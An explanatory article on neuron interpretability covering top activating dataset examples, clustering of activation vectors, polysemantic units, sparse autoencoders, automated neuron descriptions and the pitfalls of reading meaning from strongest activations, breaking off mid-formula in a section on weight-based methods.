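# Finding what activates a neuron: top dataset examples, activation clusters, and optimisation that starts from them

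## Neurons, activation vectors and polysemantic units

An artificial neural network is a computer program that turns an input, such as a photograph or a passage of text, into an output by passing numbers through a series of layers. Each layer contains many small calculating units called neurons. Training adjusts the neurons until the network does its task well, so its builders do not know in advance what any one neuron will respond to. A common way to find out is to run a large collection of inputs (a probing dataset) through the trained network and look at the neuron's top examples, the inputs that activate it most strongly. *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization* (Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune, 2019) traces the idea to neuroscience in the 1950s, when David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel showed images to a cat while recording from its visual cortex and found a cell that fired strongly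 for edges at a certain orientation.

Unlike that cell, many artificial neurons respond to several unrelated things, and many properties of the input appear only in the pattern of activity across several neurons. Researchers therefore also sort inputs into groups by the activity they cause, which is recorded in a table of numbers. They can then use single examples or group averages as starting points or targets for activation maximisation, which changes an input step by step to increase a chosen neuron's response.

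### What the numbers are

A neuron multiplies each number it receives from the previous layer by a weight, adds up the products and passes the sum through a simple function. *Neuron Interpretation* (Feucht and Bau, 2024) gives an example in which a neuron with weights 0.34, −0.02 and 1.01 receives the numbers 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6. The weighted sum is 0.666. The function in this example is the ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero, so the neuron's activation is also 0.666. A second neuron in the same layer gives 1.57 for the same input, and a third, whose sum is negative, gives 0. The three outputs form the layer's activation vector, (0.67, 1.57, 0).

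In a convolutional network, the classic design for images, each neuron runs repeatedly over overlapping patches of the picture and outputs a grid of numbers, one for each location. Some researchers call the whole grid a neuron, while others call it a channel and use "neuron" for a single entry. *Feature Visualization* (2017), an article on synthesising images that excite parts of a network, uses the second convention, where layer[x, y, z] is the neuron at location (x, y) in channel z and layer[:, :, z] is the channel. A "unit" can be either one neuron or one channel, and its output for an input is a single number at each position.

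An activation vector in an image network therefore belongs to one location and lists the outputs of all the channels there. *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases* (2019) ran a million photographs through InceptionV1, an image classifier, and kept the vector at one randomly chosen location in each. This produced a million vectors of perhaps 512 numbers each.

For a language model, the positions are tokens, the words and word fragments into which the model's software splits a text. Researchers usually study neurons in the model's MLP (multi-layer perceptron) blocks, which process each token position separately. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write the standard block as W₂σ(W₁h + b₁) + b₂, where h is the block's input vector at a token, W₁ and W₂ are tables of weights, b₁ and b₂ are constants, and σ is a function such as the ReLU that acts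 on each entry separately. A neuron's activation at that token is one entry of σ(W₁h + b₁). The same word can produce different activations in different sentences because other parts of the model have already mixed information from other positions into h.

Reading the activations before W₂ matters because W₂ mixes the entries together again. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) looked for the smallest set of units sufficient for Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta, to handle tests of subject-verb agreement. They needed about a hundred times fewer units when they read the activations before W₂ than when they read the block's output after it.

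### The table and its columns

Suppose a researcher runs a probing dataset through a network and records the activations at one position in a table, with one row per input and one column per unit. This invented example has six photographs and three units.

| Input | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog 1 | 9 | 8 | 0 |
| Dog 2 | 8 | 9 | 1 |
| Violin 1 | 9 | 0 | 8 |
| Violin 2 | 8 | 1 | 9 |
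| Sea 1 | 0 | 8 | 9 |
| Sea 2 | 1 | 9 | 8 |

Sorting a column from high to low gives that unit's top examples. The top four for unit 1 are the two dogs and the two violins, with activations of 8 and 9, while the seas score only 0 and 1. Unit 2 responds most to the dogs and the seas, and unit 3 to the violins and the seas. Dog 2 and Sea 2 tie for the highest activation on unit 2, at 9, so a researcher who kept only one top picture would miss that the unit responds to both dogs and seas.

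All three units are polysemantic, meaning that each responds strongly to several unrelated kinds of input. A well-known real example is a unit in InceptionV1 that *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) describes as responding to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. Images synthesised to excite the unit contain a cat's eyes and whiskers, furry legs and shiny car fronts as separate things, so *Zoom In* rejects the idea that the unit detects some subtle visual property shared by cats and cars.

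Such units are common in language models too. The essay *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* cites a study by Mor Geva and colleagues in which neurons of a small language model fired on an average of 3.6 identifiable patterns. In OpenAI's *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, GPT-4 wrote a short explanation for each of GPT-2's 307,200 neurons. Only a little over 1,000 of the explanations scored at least 0.8, the level at which they account for most of a neuron's strongest activity. This result is weaker evidence of polysemanticity, because an explanation can also fail when the explainer is poor, and OpenAI found that GPT-4 was worse than people at explaining neurons.

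There are two reasons to be careful with the label. First, the definition from Barez and colleagues requires both that the unit activates highly for two unrelated concepts and that changing its output changes the network's behaviour with respect to both. The toy table doesn't show whether unit 1 meets the second condition, because it records only what the unit does when dogs and violins appear, not what later layers do with the result. Second, whether concepts count as "unrelated" depends on who is looking. A commenter on the *Superposition* essay imagines a unit that tracks the entropy of a physical system. Someone who had never studied thermodynamics would see its activation rise both when things get warmer and when two gases mix, and would call it polysemantic.

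### The rows as points

Each row of the table is an activation vector, and its three numbers can be read as the coordinates of a point. The points for a layer's activation vectors lie in its activation space, which has one axis for each unit. The toy network's space has three axes and a 512-channel layer's has 512, but distance is calculated the same way in both. Dog 1 and Dog 2 differ by 1 on every axis, so the squared distance between them is 1 + 1 + 1 = 3. The squared distance between Dog 1 and Violin 1 is 0 + 64 + 64 = 128.

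The rows therefore separate the kinds of photograph that each column mixes. The six points form three tight pairs, one for each kind. A group of vectors that lie close together is a cluster, and the mean of its members is its centroid. The centroids are (8.5, 8.5, 0.5) for the dogs, (8.5, 0.5, 8.5) for the violins and (0.5, 8.5, 8.5) for the seas. No photograph in the table produces any of these centroids, and there may not be any other photograph that does.

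Researchers can group six rows by eye, but for a million they need an algorithm. The usual first choice is k-means. Stuart Lloyd proposed its standard form in 1957 for encoding signals, according to the encyclopedia article *k-means clustering*. The user chooses the number of clusters, k, and the algorithm tries to minimise the sum of the squared distances from each row to the centroid of its cluster. It begins with k starting centroids and alternates between two steps.

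1. Assign each row to the nearest centroid.
2. Replace each centroid with the average of the rows assigned to it.

Neither step can raise the sum, and the algorithm stops when no row changes cluster.

Take k = 3 and start from Dog 1, Violin 1 and Sea 1. The squared distances from the other three rows are:

| Row | To Dog 1 | To Violin 1 | To Sea 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog 2 | 3 | 131 | 129 |
| Violin 2 | 131 | 3 | 113 |
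| Sea 2 | 129 | 145 | 3 |

Each row joins the cluster for its own kind. Averaging the two rows in each cluster gives the three centroids above and reduces the sum of squared distances from 9 to 4.5. A second pass leaves the clusters and centroids unchanged.

If the algorithm starts from Violin 1, Violin 2 and Sea 1, as a random draw of three rows might, it ends with a poor clustering. Sea 2 joins Sea 1. Dog 1 is slightly closer to Violin 1 (128 against 131) and Dog 2 to Violin 2 (128, against 129 for Sea 1), so each dog joins a violin, and the new centroids are (9, 4, 4), (8, 5, 5) and (0.5, 8.5, 8.5). Every dog and every violin is now at squared distance 32 from its own centroid and 35 from the other mixed one, so no row changes cluster and the algorithm stops. Two of the final clusters each hold one dog and one violin, and the sum of squared distances is 129.5, almost 29 times the best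 value.

The standard defences are to run the algorithm from several starts and keep the lowest sum, or to choose the start more carefully. Arthur and Vassilvitskii's *k-means++* takes the second approach. It picks starting rows one at a time, with probability proportional to the squared distance from the nearest row already chosen. After Violin 1, it would pick Violin 2 with probability 3/553, or about once in 184 draws, compared with once in five for a uniform draw. Arthur and Vassilvitskii proved that the expected sum is within a factor of the lowest possible sum, and that this factor grows only with the logarithm of k, a guarantee that plain k-means lacks.

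The choice of k is harder to automate, because the best achievable sum never increases with k. In the toy table it is 260.5 for one cluster, 132.5 for two, 4.5 for three and 3 for four, and it reaches zero when every row has its own cluster. People often look for the k where the steep fall ends, which here is three. With k = 2, the algorithm would still return two clusters without any warning, even though one of them would mix two kinds.

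### Directions and distributed features

Clustering can pick out the dogs in the table, and so can arithmetic on its columns. Adding units 1 and 2 and subtracting unit 3 gives the dogs scores of 17 and 16, while the other four photographs score between −1 and 2. A weighted combination of a layer's units, here with weights (1, 1, −1), is a direction in activation space. A single unit is also a direction, with weight 1 on itself and 0 on every other unit.

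"Contains a dog" is a distributed feature of the toy network, meaning a property of the input that the network represents by a pattern over several units. The layer as a whole distinguishes inputs that contain a dog from those that don't, although no single column does.

One reason to study single units, even though any direction can be studied, is that σ acts on each unit separately, which gives the units' own axes a special role in the computation. Evidence from images weakly supports this focus. *Feature Visualization* reports that random directions often look interpretable, but less often than single units do. However, a unit can respond to a mix of distinct features simply because their directions don't line up with the units' axes. In *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) take two features that each occupy one unit and rotate the arrangement by 45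 degrees. Both units then respond to both features, although the two directions remain at right angles and no information is lost.

In superposition, a layer represents more features than it has units. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, trained small networks that did this when the features were sparse, meaning that each was absent from most inputs. The features interfere with one another because their directions can no longer all be at right angles. Shi and colleagues describe three features in two dimensions, at 120 degrees to one another. When one feature is present, reading along the other two directions gives negative values, which a ReLU removes, so recovery is exact. When all three are equally present, they cancel to zero, and the layer's activations are the same as if none were present. Olah and colleagues reported what looks like a natural case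 in InceptionV1, where one layer has a clean car detector and the next spreads the car feature over units that mostly detect dogs. Superposition makes polysemantic units unavoidable, but polysemantic units can also occur without it. The toy table has them even though it has only three kinds of picture for its three units, and Barez and colleagues cite work showing that training can produce them even when there are enough units for all the features.

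If features outnumber units, we need more directions than the layer has axes. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a model trained to rewrite each activation vector as a sum of a few directions from a large learned set. In *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024), an encoder computes a strength fᵢ = ReLU(wᵢ·x + cᵢ) for every direction dᵢ, and a decoder rebuilds the vector x as b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …. Training sets wᵢ, cᵢ, dᵢ and b to minimise the squared error of the rebuilt vector plus a penalty on the strengths, which pushes most of them to zero. With the directions (1, 1, 0), (1, 0, 1) and (0, 1, 1), Dog 1 becomes 8.5 times the first, with a small error. A photograph of a dog by the sea could use two directions at once, whereas k-means would have to put it in one cluster. Templeton and colleagues trained SAEs with up to 34 million directions on Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet.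 On average, fewer than 300 directions were active at any token, and the rebuilt vectors captured at least 65% of the variance. About 65% of the directions in the largest SAE never became active in a sample of ten million tokens.

Neurons are still useful units of analysis alongside SAE directions. In the subject-verb tests, Arora and colleagues found that about 200 MLP neurons could reproduce the model's preference for the right verb form almost perfectly, with all the other neurons held at their average values. With a better method of scoring each neuron's contribution, they needed about as few neurons as SAE directions, and they avoided the SAE's reconstruction error.

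## How the inputs that most activate a neuron are found

Sorting a column of the toy table was easy because each photograph had one number per unit. In a real network, a unit outputs a number at every position of every input, and the probing dataset may contain millions of inputs. Researchers therefore have to decide what to rank and how to find the top of the ranking without storing all of it.

### The definition and its variants

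Write a(x, p) for the activation of a chosen unit at position p of input x. The probing dataset supplies one pair (x, p) for each token of each text, or for each location in each image. The unit's top-k set is a set T of k pairs such that

a(x, p) ≥ a(x′, p′) for every pair (x, p) in T and every pair (x′, p′) outside T.

The set is unique unless pairs tie for last place. Ties are common for units that end in a ReLU, because most of their activations may be exactly zero. If such a unit's activation is above zero on only three pairs, the other 17 members of its "top 20" are arbitrary.

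Researchers usually want k different inputs, so they first reduce each input to one score, usually the maximum, s(x) = maxₚ a(x, p). Apart from ties, ranking by s gives the same inputs as reading down the list of pairs and skipping any input that has already appeared. Other scores can give quite different results, as these four invented excerpts of four tokens show.

| Excerpt | Activations | Maximum | Mean | Largest absolute value |
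|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0, 0, 9, 0 | 9 | 2.25 | 9 |
| B | 4, 5, 4, 5 | 5 | 4.5 | 5 |
| C | 8, 0, 8, 0 | 8 | 4 | 8 |
| D | 0, −12, 0, 1 | 1 | −2.75 | 12 |

Excerpt A ranks first by maximum activation, B by mean and D by absolute value. The maximum suits a unit that responds to a particular word, and the mean suits one that responds to a lasting property, such as the language of the whole passage. If the researcher ranks pairs and takes the top three, C fills two of the three places. This repetition is worse in images, where neighbouring locations cover overlapping patches, so one photograph of a brick wall could fill the whole list.

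Using absolute values changes the ranking only for units whose activations can go below zero. *FADE* (Puri, Jain and colleagues, 2025), a framework for testing written descriptions of units, ranks texts by their highest activation when collecting examples to describe, but by their largest absolute activation when choosing texts to test the description. A unit with strong negative activations may therefore do badly in the test, because its description was based only on its positive ones.

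Duplicates are another problem, since a licence notice that occurs 20 times in a web corpus can take 20 places in the list of top examples. Puri and colleagues split their corpus into sentences, dropped the shortest and longest 5%, and deleted repeats, which left 88.7 million sentences. Dropping the extremes of length also makes the ranking fairer, because a longer text has more positions where the neuron could activate strongly.

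The definition also works for directions, with the weighted sum of the units' activations in place of a(x, p).

### Keeping only the leaders

A program can find the top k inputs for every unit in one pass through the dataset by keeping a short list for each unit.

1. Run a batch of inputs through the network. For each unit and input, find the highest activation and its position.
2. If the unit's list has fewer than k entries, add this one.
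3. Otherwise, compare it with the lowest activation on the list, and replace that entry if the new one is higher.
4. Delete the batch's activations and load the next batch.

The result is exact because an input drops off the list only when k others have activated the neuron at least as strongly. Several machines can each process part of the dataset and merge their lists at the end, because any member of the overall top k must also be in the top k of its own part.

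*The Importance of Prompt Tuning for Automated Neuron Explanations* (Lee, Oikarinen and colleagues, 2023) reports that OpenAI's study of GPT-2 XL covered the model's 307,200 MLP neurons and used 60,000 random excerpts of 64 tokens, or 3.84 million tokens. Storing every activation as a 4-byte number would take about 4.7 terabytes (3.84 million × 307,200 × 4 bytes). Storing 20 entries per neuron, each with an activation, an excerpt number and a position at 4 bytes each, takes 74 megabytes in total. Keeping all 64 activations for each listed excerpt, so that a display can mark the tokens later, adds about 1.6 gigabytes.

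Running the model takes almost all the computing time. A common rule of thumb is two arithmetic operations per parameter per token, so a model with 1.5 billion parameters needs about 1.2 × 10¹⁶ operations for this dataset. A chip that sustains 10¹⁴ operations per second would finish in about two minutes. Finding the maxima takes about 1.2 × 10¹² comparisons, one for every ten thousand of the model's operations. Few of these comparisons change a list. If the excerpts arrive in random order, the i-th excerpt enters a full list of k excerpts with probability k/i, so a list of 20 changes only about 180 times over 60,000 excerpts.

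Larger searches take more GPU time mainly because they use more text. Puri and colleagues searched 2.28 billion tokens for the top examples of all 458,752 MLP neurons in Llama 3.1 8B, which took 361 GPU-hours. The rule of thumb gives about 100 hours at 10¹⁴ operations per second, which is too low by a factor of less than four. They needed 524 hours for just 16,384 SAE directions in the smaller model Gemma 2 2B, because their code handled one layer's SAE at a time. At their assumed price of a dollar per GPU-hour, a thousand neurons cost about 80 cents and a thousand of those SAE directions cost $32. It is therefore cheaper to record as many units as possible in each pass.

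### Answering questions that come later

The researcher can use the short lists only for the question they had in mind before the pass. Someone who notices an odd photograph may want to find others that produce similar activations on three particular units. The lists can't be used for this, because the similar photographs may not be at the top for any of the three.

*DeepEverest* (He, Daum and colleagues, 2021) describes a system that finds either the k inputs with the highest activations on a chosen group of units or the k inputs most similar to a given input on that group. He, Daum and colleagues measured the two obvious alternatives using ResNet50, an image classifier, and 10,000 photographs. Storing all the activations took 1.35 terabytes. Storing none meant running the network on every photograph for each query, which took 121.4 of the query's 121.6 seconds on an Nvidia K80, an old chip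 even then. Searching the activations faster would have saved almost no time, so the way to speed up queries was to run the network on fewer photographs.

For each unit, DeepEverest stores a coarse ranking of the inputs by activation. It divides the ranked inputs into partitions of equal size and records which partition each input belongs to, along with the highest and lowest activation in each partition. With eight partitions, storing an input's partition takes 3 bits, while storing its activation would take 32.

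A query for the inputs most similar to a given target then runs as follows.

1. Run the network on the target to get its exact activations on the chosen units.
2. For each unit, put the partitions in order of their distance from the target's activation, starting with the one that contains the target.
3. Run the network on the inputs in each unit's nearest unread partition, compute their distances from the target, and keep the best k.
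4. Calculate the smallest distance that any input not yet run could have. If the k-th best distance so far is no larger, stop. Otherwise, repeat step 3.

The lower limit in step 4 comes from the partitions. Once the program has read every input whose activation on a unit lies within some range around the target's, any unread input differs from the target on that unit by at least the distance to the nearer edge of the range. The program combines these gaps across the units to get the limit. In an example from He and colleagues with six inputs and three units, the program looks for the two inputs closest to one of the six. After the first round, the best two are at distances 0.3 and 1.5, but an unread input could still be as close as 0.2. After the second round, no unread input can be closer than 1.7, so the program stops with the right answer, having run the network on only five of the six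 inputs.

A query for the highest activations works the same way, with an imaginary target whose activations are infinite. To speed up these queries, DeepEverest also stores the exact values of the strongest small fraction of each unit's activations and records which input produced each one. In the ResNet50 test, this fraction was 0.74%, or 74 photographs per unit.

He and colleagues proved that, for each unit, their method reads at most two partitions' worth of inputs more than the classic algorithm would with complete sorted lists. Using a fifth of the storage the full table needs, it answered highest-activation queries on ResNet50 2.7 to 63 times faster than running the network on every photograph again. The advantage shrinks as the group of units grows. In a late layer of a smaller image network, with 64 partitions, a similarity query required running the network on 159 of 10,000 images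 for one unit, 618 for three and 2,227 for ten. With more units, the distances between inputs become more alike, so the program can rule out fewer inputs. An index like this therefore suits queries about a few units, and would probably save little when the distance covers all 512 channels of a layer.

Storing every activation is more practical for units that are usually at zero. *Circuit Insights* (Golimblevskaia, Jain and colleagues, 2025) did this for transcoders, which are similar to SAEs but approximate a whole MLP block using many rarely active units. The nonzero activations for 24 million tokens took up about 12 gigabytes per layer, after five hours on one GPU. They covered each unit's whole range of activations, including the highest.

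### Showing an example

A photograph at the top of a list may contain a dog, a lawn and a fence, although the unit responded to only one patch of it. In a convolutional network, the activation at one location depends on a limited area of the image, called the receptive field, and a display can crop the photograph to that area. The crop is small in early layers but may cover most of the photograph in late ones, so displays often use the unit's grid of activations instead. They stretch the grid to the size of the image and hide the regions where the activation is below a threshold. Neither method can separate things that share a patch. Nguyen and colleagues give the example of a bird on a branch, where the unit may be responding to either.

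Text examples are usually shown as a window of tokens around the one with the highest activation, with activations marked by colour, brackets or numbers. In GPT-style models, a token's activation depends only on that token and the ones before it, so the words that follow may help the reader but cannot have affected the activation. The length of the window seems to matter little for some purposes. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) used explanations written from top examples to check whether SAE directions that point the same way also have similar meanings, and found much the same trend with windows of 8, 16, 32 and 64 tokens.

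The marks show where a unit was active, but the cause may lie elsewhere. Golimblevskaia and colleagues describe a transcoder unit in Gemma 2 2B that was most active on tokens with no clear common theme. They traced which earlier tokens had contributed most through the model's attention heads, the parts that move information between positions. These tokens showed that the unit responded to things already mentioned in the text or marked with words such as "the", "this" or "former". Their display hides every token that did not contribute much.

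Displays can also include weaker examples, partly because people who judge explanations usually see only the strongest inputs, which makes their verdicts unreliable (Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues, *Beyond Top Activations*). *Leveraging dataset examples for the interpretation of back-box deep learning models* (Kherraz, 2020) presents a tool that arranges a dataset's images in a histogram by their activation on a neuron, so that the user can look at any part of the range. The k inputs with the lowest activations are informative only for units whose activations can be negative. For a ReLU unit, they are a random selection of the inputs for which its activation is zero.

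A random sample of texts from the range would contain mostly weak activations, because strong ones are rare. Golimblevskaia and colleagues correct for this by dividing the range into 20 bins and giving each text in a bin of n texts the weight 1/n^0.9. The total weight of a bin is then n^0.1, so a bin with a thousand times as many texts as another is only about twice as likely to supply the first draw.

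These displays have grown with the tools. In 2019, Nguyen and colleagues described looking at a unit's top nine images as common practice, and warned that the nine might show only one of the kinds of feature the unit prefers. Today Neuronpedia, a public website for exploring the insides of language models, lets users search more than 50 million SAE directions and other vectors, either by their written explanations or by running text through a model to see which respond most. Its page for one SAE direction in Llama 3.1 8B draws on 24,576 texts of 128 tokens each, or about 3.1 million tokens from a corpus of 627 billion. That is about one token in 200,000, so the page almost certainly lacks the corpus's true top examples.

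Software agents now use top examples too. Atkinson and Feucht (2024), in *Automated Interpretability*, describe MAIA, a system in which GPT-4V investigates units of an image network. One of its tools fetches the images that most activate a unit. Other tools generate or edit images, so the agent can test guesses it forms from the top examples.

### From examples to written descriptions

People can't look through hundreds of thousands of lists of examples, so researchers have automated the step of describing them. *Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features* (Hernandez, Schwettmann and colleagues, 2022) introduced MILAN, an influential system for images. MILAN writes a free-form phrase instead of choosing a label from a fixed list of concepts, as earlier methods did.

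MILAN begins with an exemplar set, E = {x : f(x) > η}, where x is an image patch, f is the unit's activation and η is a threshold. (The exemplars in clustering are activation vectors, not inputs.) The full set would be enormous, so MILAN uses only the 15 images that activate the unit most. It sets η at the 99th percentile of the unit's activations and masks the regions where the activation is below η.

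To learn how people describe such sets, Hernandez and colleagues showed the exemplar sets of about 20,000 units from seven networks to three people each, and asked what the visible regions had in common. They used the 60,000 answers to train two models. One estimates p(d | E), the probability that a person would give description d for the set E. The other estimates p(d), the probability of that description for any unit at all. MILAN looks for the description with the highest value of

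log p(d | E) − λ log p(d), with λ = 0.2.

The second term favours specific descriptions over generic ones. Suppose "animals" has probability 0.2 for this set and 0.1 in general, while "grass near animals" has probability 0.1 for this set and 0.001 in general. An ordinary captioning system would choose "animals" because it is more likely for the set. With natural logarithms, MILAN's formula gives "animals" −1.15 and "grass near animals" −0.92, so it chooses the more specific phrase. With λ = 1, the formula would be pointwise mutual information, a standard measure that penalises common words such as "the" so heavily that the phrases stop being fluent.

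Hernandez and colleagues compared MILAN's descriptions with human descriptions of networks left out of the training data, using a text similarity score on which higher is better. The preference for specific phrases raised the score on all four networks by 0.01 to 0.08, to between 0.31 and 0.38. Some descriptions were incomplete. For example, MILAN's description of a unit that responded to both dog faces and cupcakes left out the cupcakes.

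The best-known protocol for language models is the one Steven Bills and colleagues at OpenAI used on GPT-2 in 2023. It ranks the 60,000 excerpts by the neuron's highest activation on any single token and takes the top five. GPT-4 receives these as a list of tokens, each followed by the neuron's activation on a scale from 0 to 10, and writes a short explanation of what activates the neuron. A second copy of GPT-4 uses only the explanation to predict the neuron's activation at each token of other excerpts. The explanation's score is the correlation between predicted and actual activations.

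*Neuropsychology and Explainability of AI* (2024), which reuses the OpenAI data, reports that showing GPT-4 more than five top excerpts did little for the scores, and that including weaker excerpts lowered them. This supports using top excerpts alone only if the score is a good test of an explanation across the neuron's whole range of activation. Because many neurons are rarely active, a random set of test excerpts may contain almost no activity to predict. OpenAI therefore also reported scores on a mixture of top and random excerpts, which favours explanations that fit the top excerpts. Even on this mixture, Atkinson and Feucht report an average score of only 0.147 for neurons in layer 10. A later test, *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023), found high error rates even among the explanations in which the method was most confident.

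The format of the examples also affects the explanations, at least with weaker explainers. Lee and colleagues replaced the long list of tokens and numbers with the plain excerpt, followed by the tokens that most activated the neuron. This shortened the prompt from 2,338 tokens to 959. With GPT-3.5 as the explainer, the average score rose from 0.172 to 0.212, and human raters also preferred the new explanations. With GPT-4, the formats did not differ significantly. EleutherAI, a research group that works on open models, has tried adding information about the output to the prompt and asking the explainer to consider which next words the unit makes more likely, as well as which words activate it.

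Puri and colleagues changed how the examples are selected, to avoid outliers at the very top. Their rule, MaxAct*, ranks the texts by their highest token activation, keeps the top 1,000 for each unit and draws a uniform random sample from these, typically of 15. Even the 1,000th text is extreme, since the pool is only about 0.001% of the 88.7 million sentences. But the explainer receives very different examples than it would under OpenAI's rule. The strongest text has a 1.5% chance of being in the sample, and about 93% of samples contain none of the top five.

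In a test on 1,000 randomly chosen directions from the SAE with 16,384 directions, MaxAct* descriptions did better than the ones on Neuronpedia. Average clarity, which measures whether texts written to fit the description activate the unit more than ordinary texts do, was 0.57 against 0.43. Purity, which measures whether strong activations occur only on texts that fit, was 0.69 against 0.60. The comparison doesn't isolate the sampling rule, because the prompts and the text corpus also differed. Puri and colleagues tested the number of examples on its own and found that going from 5 to 50 raised clarity from 0.56 to 0.60 for the SAE directions and from 0.63 to 0.69 for ordinary neurons.

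MaxAct* still samples only from the strongest activations, so it can miss a unit's less common uses. Golimblevskaia and colleagues argue that when one kind of input dominates the strongest activations, the description almost always covers only that kind. They therefore sample from the whole range of activations and group the examples before describing them. However, their best descriptions came from the strongest activations in the 2.3-billion-token corpus, ahead of those from the whole range in the 24-million-token one. The larger corpus has about a hundred times more text, so the result may mean only that the extra text made up for the narrower selection.

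Random sampling also adds noise to the evaluation. In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026) repeatedly explained and scored SAE directions, changing one part of the process at a time. In the small language model Pythia-160M, the random draw of examples accounted for 59% of the variance in the prediction score that OpenAI introduced, while the design of the SAE accounted for less than 7%. The ten best-explained directions under one draw overlapped with the ten best under another about as much as expected by chance. Average scores over many directions changed much less, so they are safer to compare than the score of a single direction from a single draw.

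## What top examples do and do not show about a neuron

If a unit's top examples are all photographs of birds, it is natural to conclude that the unit represents birds. The conclusion needs three premises:

1. The probing dataset contains the things the unit responds to.
2. The unit's strongest responses are typical of what it does.
3. The property that the top examples share is what makes the unit respond.

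### Gaps in the probing dataset

Unit 2 in the toy table responds to dogs and seas. Without the two sea photographs, it would look like a dog detector, and the remaining four rows would not reveal the mistake.

Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) describe a real case in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*. They ran 624,712 sentences through BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018. The sentences came from four datasets: questions from the website Quora, Wikipedia passages from a question-answering test, a random sample of Wikipedia, and online novels. For each sentence, they recorded the final layer's 768 activations at the marker that BERT places before the text. Researchers often use these activations as a summary of the whole sentence.

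Neuron 221 seemed to have a clear meaning in each dataset. Its top examples on Quora included questions about the meaning of songs by Eric Clapton and Johnny Cash. In the question-answering passages, they included historical sentences that began with a date, and in the novels, characters taking a document out of a briefcase, a business card out of a pocket and a walkie-talkie out of a coat. Many other neurons behaved similarly. On average, annotators found 2.5 distinct patterns per neuron in the top examples across the four datasets.

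One cause is that each dataset covers a narrow range of English. A simple classifier could usually identify a sentence's dataset from its activation vector, so the sentences that activate a neuron most strongly in each dataset lie in different parts of activation space. Merging the datasets would not necessarily reveal all the patterns. When Bolukbasi and colleagues compared a neuron's top ten activations in two datasets, all ten from one dataset were higher than all ten from the other in 62% of cases, so a merged top ten would have come entirely from one dataset. It is therefore safer to rank each dataset separately.

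Most of the apparent meaning was specific to a dataset, but some held across datasets. For 915 common tokens, Bolukbasi and colleagues sorted the sentences into fifths by a neuron's activation and checked whether the token became steadily more or less frequent from the lowest fifth to the highest. Within a single dataset, 23% to 30% of neuron-token pairs passed this test, compared with 1.7% expected by chance (2 of the 120 possible orders). Only 1.9% passed in all four datasets, but that is still far more than the roughly one in 13 million expected by chance if the datasets are independent.

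These "neurons" are entries in a layer's output, and randomly chosen directions produced the same illusion. The problem could be smaller for neurons inside an MLP block, because their axes have a special role.

One remedy is to use broader data. *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) studies neurons that promote a particular next token, using text from the Pile, a corpus made up of many smaller collections. Each neuron's top prompts came from at least two of these collections, which makes it less likely that the pattern is specific to one. But this is a weak check, because two collections can be very similar. In the BERT study, for example, two of the four datasets come from Wikipedia.

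A larger dataset is also more likely to include rare inputs. Suppose one excerpt in every 60,000 contains a certain kind of text. A random sample of 60,000 excerpts, the number OpenAI used for GPT-2, will contain none of it with probability (1 − 1/60,000)^60,000, or about 37%. With three times as many excerpts, the probability falls to 5%.

*Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) treats the choice of data as a source of statistical error. It measures how much a neuron's explanation varies by using a bootstrap, which repeats the analysis on many resampled versions of the data. This gives a set of possible concepts for each neuron, with a guarantee on the probability that the set includes the true one. Resampling can expose an explanation that depends on a few examples that happened to be in the data, but it can't add a kind of input that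 the original data lacks. For example, resampling the Quora questions can't show how a neuron responds to other kinds of text.

Natural inputs may miss most of what a neuron does, however many we collect. In *Investigating the Encoding of Words in BERT's Neurons using Feature Textualization*, Baeumel, Vijayakumar and colleagues (2023) tried every word in BERT's vocabulary, one at a time, on 924 neurons. The best word for each neuron produced an average activation of 1.28, while activation maximisation, which could use any mixture of vocabulary entries, reached 42.5. They conclude that an explanation based on the best word captures only about 3% of a neuron's potential and is probably unfaithful.

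This is weaker evidence against natural examples than it looks. The optimised inputs are very unlike words. Their average cosine similarity to the nearest word was 0.12 (1 means the same direction), lower than the 0.15 between "sofa" and "unit". BERT never receives such inputs in normal use, so the neuron's response to them may not affect how the model processes language. The experiment also used single words, and a sentence might activate a neuron much more strongly than any of its words alone.

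### Reading descriptions from the weights

A neuron's weights determine its response to every possible input, including those that no dataset contains. But it is hard to turn thousands of weights into a description.

Golimblevskaia and colleagues do this for transcoder units with a method called WeightLens:

1. Multiply the unit's input weights by the vector that the model uses for each token in its vocabulary. Tokens with unusually high scores become candidates.
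2. Find units in earlier layers with unusually strong connections to this one, and add the tokens from their descriptions.
3. Run each candidate token through the model and keep the ones that activate the unit.

The cut-off for an unusual token score is 4 or 4.5 standard deviations, depending on the model. The method needs no text corpus or second language model to write the description, but training the transcoder beforehand takes data.

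WeightLens found descriptions for 59% of the units in GPT-2, 33% in Gemma 2 2B and 25% in Llama 3.2 1B. In Gemma, these descriptions were generally better than ones from top examples at predicting what would activate a unit. They did worse on purity, which tests whether strong activations occur only on matching text. The lower purity suggests that many units also depend on context, and a list of tokens can't express a condition such as "this word, but only in a legal document". When WeightLens found nothing, descriptions from top examples also tended to be poor, so WeightLens doesn't replace them in the hard cases.

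*Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space* (Avrahamy, Gur-Arieh and Geva, 2026) presents ROTATE, a method that splits an ordinary MLP neuron's weight vector w into several directions that are easier to interpret. ROTATE uses the model's output table U, which converts an internal vector into a score for each possible next token, so multiplying w by U scores every token in the vocabulary.

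ROTATE looks for directions where a few tokens have extreme scores and the rest have scores near the average. It measures this by kurtosis, K = E[((z − μ)/s)⁴] − 3, where z is a token's score and μ and s are the mean and standard deviation of all the scores. In a vocabulary of 1,000 tokens, K is 995 if one token scores 1 and the others 0, but −2 if half of them score 1. Starting from w, the program adjusts a reflected copy v to minimise

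−λ log(1 + K) + 1 − cos(w, v).

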